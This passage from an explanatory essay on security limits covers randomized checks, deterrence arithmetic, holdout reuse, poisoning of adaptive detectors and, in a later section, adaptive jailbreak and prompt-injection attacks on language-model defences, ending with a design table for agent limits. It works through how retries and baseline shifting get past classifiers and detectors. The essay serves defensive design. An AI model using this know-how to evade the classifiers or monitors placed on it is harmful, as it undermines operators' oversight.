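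They also report laboratory experiments in which people earned money by robbing guarded treasure. Assigning guards by ARMOR's odds worked better than assigning them by equal odds in every condition, whether the players saw all of the defence plan or none of it. Terrorists or smugglers might behave differently from these players.

In January 2009, seven stops at the airport turned up firearms, including more than 20 guns in one car. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but "not conclusive". *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that gun and drug seizures rose significantly after police began using ARMOR, which they kept using for ten years. But the police had also received a larger security budget and started running several checkpoints at once, which would probably have increased seizures even with the old repeating order. Attackers who stayed away can't be counted, and researchers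 did not have access to the arrest statistics that would allow a better comparison. Two of ARMOR's developers also worked on the 2010 evaluation.

So there is good reason to think that weighted random checks work better than a predictable sequence, but it is unknown how much safer ARMOR made the airport.

### Random checks need a consequence

A smuggler caught at a checkpoint goes to jail, and that does much of the work. If each attempt has a probability p of detection and detection ends the game, the chance of surviving n attempts is

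(1 − p)ⁿ

If a shop checks one small refund in twenty at random, a person who files 50 false claims has about an 8% chance of never being checked. The shop would catch about 92% of the people who do this.

But if the shop rejects only the claim it checked, the fraudster still keeps nineteen refunds out of twenty and has no reason to stop.

How large does the consequence have to be? A false claim for $90 earns $90 with probability 1 − p and costs the fraudster some amount L with probability p. It stops being worthwhile when

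L > 90 × (1 − p)/p

L has to be above $1,710 at a 5% rate of checks, but only above $210 at 30%. The shop can't fine anyone, but it can close the account and review that customer's earlier refunds, so the fraudster has more to lose after each success. A penalty would also help the reviewer in the earlier game. If getting caught cost the fraudster $200 and the reviewer checked transfers 63% of the time, the fraudster would lose an average of $15 on a false transfer claim and $11 on a false credit claim.

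All of this depends on the fraudster not being able to start again cheaply. As with rate limits, someone who can open a new account for a few dollars loses only those few dollars.

The same arithmetic helps an attacker who can retry without penalty. Over 100 tries, a 1% chance of success becomes 63%, as with the repeated login prompts. Randomizing a limit can then weaken it. If the shop replaces its fixed cutoff of 0.8 with one drawn at random between 0.7 and 0.9 for each message, an attack that scores 0.85 will pass a quarter of the time, though it never passed the fixed cutoff. Someone who sends it ten times has a 94% chance of getting it through.

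A cap on tries helps, although three tries would still give this attacker a 58% chance of success. It is better for the host to draw one cutoff for each customer and keep it for a period such as a month, so that sending the same message again gets the same answer. An attacker with many accounts would still get a separate draw for each one.

Random checks work best against people who have to cheat many times to make it worthwhile. A 5% check would be a poor defence against a single fraudulent transfer of $50,000, so the shop should review every payment of that size.

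### Noise around a threshold

Statisticians have studied a related problem, in which someone asks many questions and uses each answer to choose the next. An analyst who builds a predictive model usually tests it on a holdout set, which is data set aside for testing. If the analyst keeps revising and retesting the model, it gradually picks up the quirks of the holdout set, and the test no longer reliably measures how well the model predicts new data.

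Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label assigned by coin toss, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. After the analyst used the holdout set to help choose 500 attributes for a model, the model's accuracy on that set was over 63%.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question it does the following:

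1. It calculates the answer on the training data, which the analyst can already see, and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with fresh noise added and deducts one from a budget, B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04. If a model scores 0.52 in training and 0.51 on the holdout set, the analyst usually gets back 0.52 and learns only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 0.63 in training and 0.50 on the holdout set, the analyst gets back a number near 0.50, and the budget drops by one. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

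The noise matters most when a difference is close to the threshold. Without it, an analyst could find questions whose answer flips when a single record changes, and so learn about that record. With it, the answer to such a question is partly luck. Dwork and colleagues express the protection as a number, ε. If one record in the holdout set changes, the probability of any particular series of answers changes by at most a factor of e^ε, and

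ε = 2B/(σn)

where σ is the scale of the noise and n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, noise of 0.01 and a budget of 50, ε is 1, so the factor is about 2.7.

Noise alone isn't enough, because doubling the budget doubles ε and noise averages out over repeated questions. The average of 100 noisy answers is ten times as precise as one answer, so an analyst with no budget to limit their questions would eventually get the exact figure. Thresholdout can answer an enormous number of questions that stay below the threshold, because they don't use up the budget. But *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the method can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, roughly the square of the number of records.

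A host could apply this design to its classifier by adding noise to each score and allowing each customer only a few blocked messages before a person takes over, but it would lose the mathematical guarantee. A little noise can hide one record among 10,000 because that record changes an average by at most 0.0001. The classifier's cutoff, however, affects every decision, and noise large enough to hide whether it is 0.7 or 0.8 would also make many of those decisions wrong.

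The budget is also a shared limit that somebody can use up. If each analyst has a separate budget instead, analysts who pool their answers learn more than the designer intended.

### What honest users and auditors lose

If two customers make identical $90 claims, one may be paid within a minute and the other after two days. Most people accept this for a random check if they know about it, as they do at airports. Randomness is harder to defend when it decides the outcome. With a cutoff drawn between 0.7 and 0.9, an honest message that scores 0.78 has a 40% chance of being blocked, and the shop can only tell the sender that it happened by chance.

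For this reason, randomly choosing whom to review is usually fairer than randomly choosing whom to refuse. A review takes some of an honest customer's time, but the reviewer then decides based on the facts.

Random cutoffs also make debugging harder, because a programmer who resends a blocked message may see it pass. The host should record the score, the cutoff it drew and the classifier version so that staff can replay the decision exactly. Those records need protection, since anyone who could use them to predict the next cutoff could plan around it.

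An auditor can't tell from a few cases whether a random rule is being followed. If the shop promises to check 5% of refunds, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 20 contains no checks. In 1,000 refunds the auditor should find about 50 checks, and fewer than 35 would suggest that the software or the staff were skipping some. A short record can also look uneven. Pita and colleagues report that ARMOR used one checkpoint for less than 5% of the placements in one week and about 24% in the next.

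### Limits that follow recent activity

Fixed limits go out of date as a business grows or the seasons change. A shop that normally pays $1,000 a day in refunds might alert staff at $1,500. If legitimate refunds triple after Christmas, staff get an alert every day until the season ends. An adaptive alert, set at 1.5 times the previous week's daily average, would go off in the first week and then stop.

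But fraudulent refunds count towards the average too. If fraudsters add enough false claims to raise the daily total by 40% each week, it goes from $1,000 to $1,400, $1,960, $2,744 and then $3,842. No day exceeds 1.5 times the previous week's average, so after four weeks the shop is losing more than $2,800 a day without triggering an alert.

Averaging over a longer period makes this harder. If the shop compares each day with the average of the past twelve weeks, the same fraud sets off an alert in the second week. But the rise after Christmas would then cause six weeks of alerts if it lasted that long. The operator can't remove this tradeoff by adjusting the settings, because honest growth and gradual fraud can look the same in the totals.

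Adding a second, fixed limit does help. A ceiling of $2,500 a day would catch the fraud in the third week. It would also catch slower growth at the same level, but later. The shop would have to raise the ceiling by hand before Christmas, so a person would at least have to consider the increase.

Attackers can also make an adaptive system block honest people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes attacks on a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. The victim may then switch off the filter, or a competitor's orders may never arrive. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* (Rubinstein) reports that the filter's false positive rate rose to 40% when such messages made up 1% of the training mail.

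### Shifting the baseline of a network detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) report the best-known measurements of a shifted baseline in *ANTIDOTE*. They studied a detector for floods of traffic crossing an internet provider's network. Each week, the detector discards any data it flagged and learns the normal pattern of traffic across all the links from the rest. It raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from that pattern.

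The attacker in the study wanted to send a flood along one route without setting off the alarm, so it first added extra traffic to that route. The detector then learned to treat large swings there as normal.

| Preparation | Share of floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, with 10% more traffic on average | 28% |
| Three weeks, with traffic growing 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, with traffic growing 15% a week | Over 70% |

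Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker with a 28% chance of success could try again. If the attempts were independent, three would give a 63% chance of at least one success, though each failure would raise an alarm.

Throwing out flagged data hardly protected the detector from slow attacks. When traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic. Each week's training made the next week's slightly larger addition look normal.

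The one-week result came from recorded traffic on Abilene, a US research network. The team used artificial traffic for the longer attacks because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector worked inconsistently even without an attacker. Using artificial traffic probably makes the three-week figures less exact, but it hardly favours adaptive detectors, which are designed to cope with change.

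The repair, called ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures normal variation. The original used variance, which squares each deviation from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the middle value of the distances from the median. For the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100, the average is 28 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 40. The median is 10 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the reading of 100 barely affects either. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm level from medians instead of averages.

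With this change, planted traffic shifted the detector's baseline much less, and the detector rejected more of it. When nobody was attacking, its error rates were close to the original's, which is unusual among defences against planned attacks.

Medians resist extreme values only when those values make up less than half of the data. In the shop's case, every day of the week is 40% higher, so the median rises as fast as the average and the shop would still need its fixed ceiling.

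*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* reaches a similar conclusion about a simpler detector. An unconstrained attacker can shift the baseline effectively, but the attack becomes very hard if the operator imposes an outside constraint, such as a limit on how many false alarms the detector may cause before someone steps in. A rise in false alarms can be a warning, because a baseline that has moved towards an attack tends to make honest activity look strange.

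### Tests on language models

There is little good evidence about randomized limits for language models, but much more about how defences in general hold up when the attacker adapts. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Earlier evaluations had mostly used a fixed list of attacks or weak automated ones. None of the 12 was robust against attackers who studied each defence and worked hard to beat it. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, including those where the fixed attacks had always failed.

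The older tests measured defences against attacks chosen before those defences existed, so they left out the follower in the Stackelberg game, the attacker who responds to the defence.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) is more encouraging. It combines protection for the user's prompt with protection for the model's answer. Of the defences compared, this combination had the lowest attack success on both models tested, without refusing more often. The adaptive attacker still found 664 attacks that worked against a defended model, and 366 that worked against the same models undefended. These counts cover different numbers of defences, so they don't show that defending a model made it weaker.

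Neither result isolates the effect of randomness. The closest evidence is CAISI's finding that hijacking attacks succeed more often when the attacker can retry. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so each retry gives the attacker another chance to succeed. Anyone who proposes a random defence for an agent should therefore report how often attacks succeed after many attempts. A defence that stops 95% of single attempts has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50.

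Learning from attacks has better theoretical support. Rubinstein's dissertation models a defender who repeatedly divides a security budget among possible attack routes. If the defender keeps moving money towards the routes that attackers have used, the attacker's return falls over time to about what it would be against the best fixed plan. In many cases the defender does much better than with a plan made in advance. The model assumes that the defender notices the attacks and can withstand the early losses, which is fairly realistic for false refunds of $90 but not for a stolen customer database.

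### Choosing for each limit

Most limits on an agent should stay fixed, because they exist to cap losses and a cap still works when attackers know it. Randomization is most useful for choosing what people review, and adaptive limits are most useful for alerts about seasonal activity.

| Limit | Choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Money or tokens per task | Fixed maximum, perhaps released in stages | The host can verify progress without relying on the agent or an outsider |
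| Tool calls per task | Fixed | Long honest tasks fit under it, or a person can raise it |
| Requests per account | Fixed | Accounts are costly to open in large numbers |
| Shared quota | Adaptive, lending out unused capacity | Known customers keep a reserved part |
| Failed logins | Fixed count, with waits that depend on context | A second factor or a long key protects the account from guessing |
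| Amount that a safety check reads | Fixed | The host blocks whatever the check did not read |
| Response to a refusal or missing verdict | Fixed | The host never counts it as a pass |
| Classifier cutoff | Fixed between updates, with random review of messages that pass | Staff can act against senders, and retries are limited |
| Review of large or irreversible payments | Fixed, covering all of them | Reviewers have time to look properly |
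| Review of small payments | Random, weighted by the amount at stake | One draw per claim, and a false claim costs more than the refund it loses |
| Alert on total refunds or spending | Adaptive, under a fixed ceiling | Outsiders produce too little of the baseline to move it quickly |
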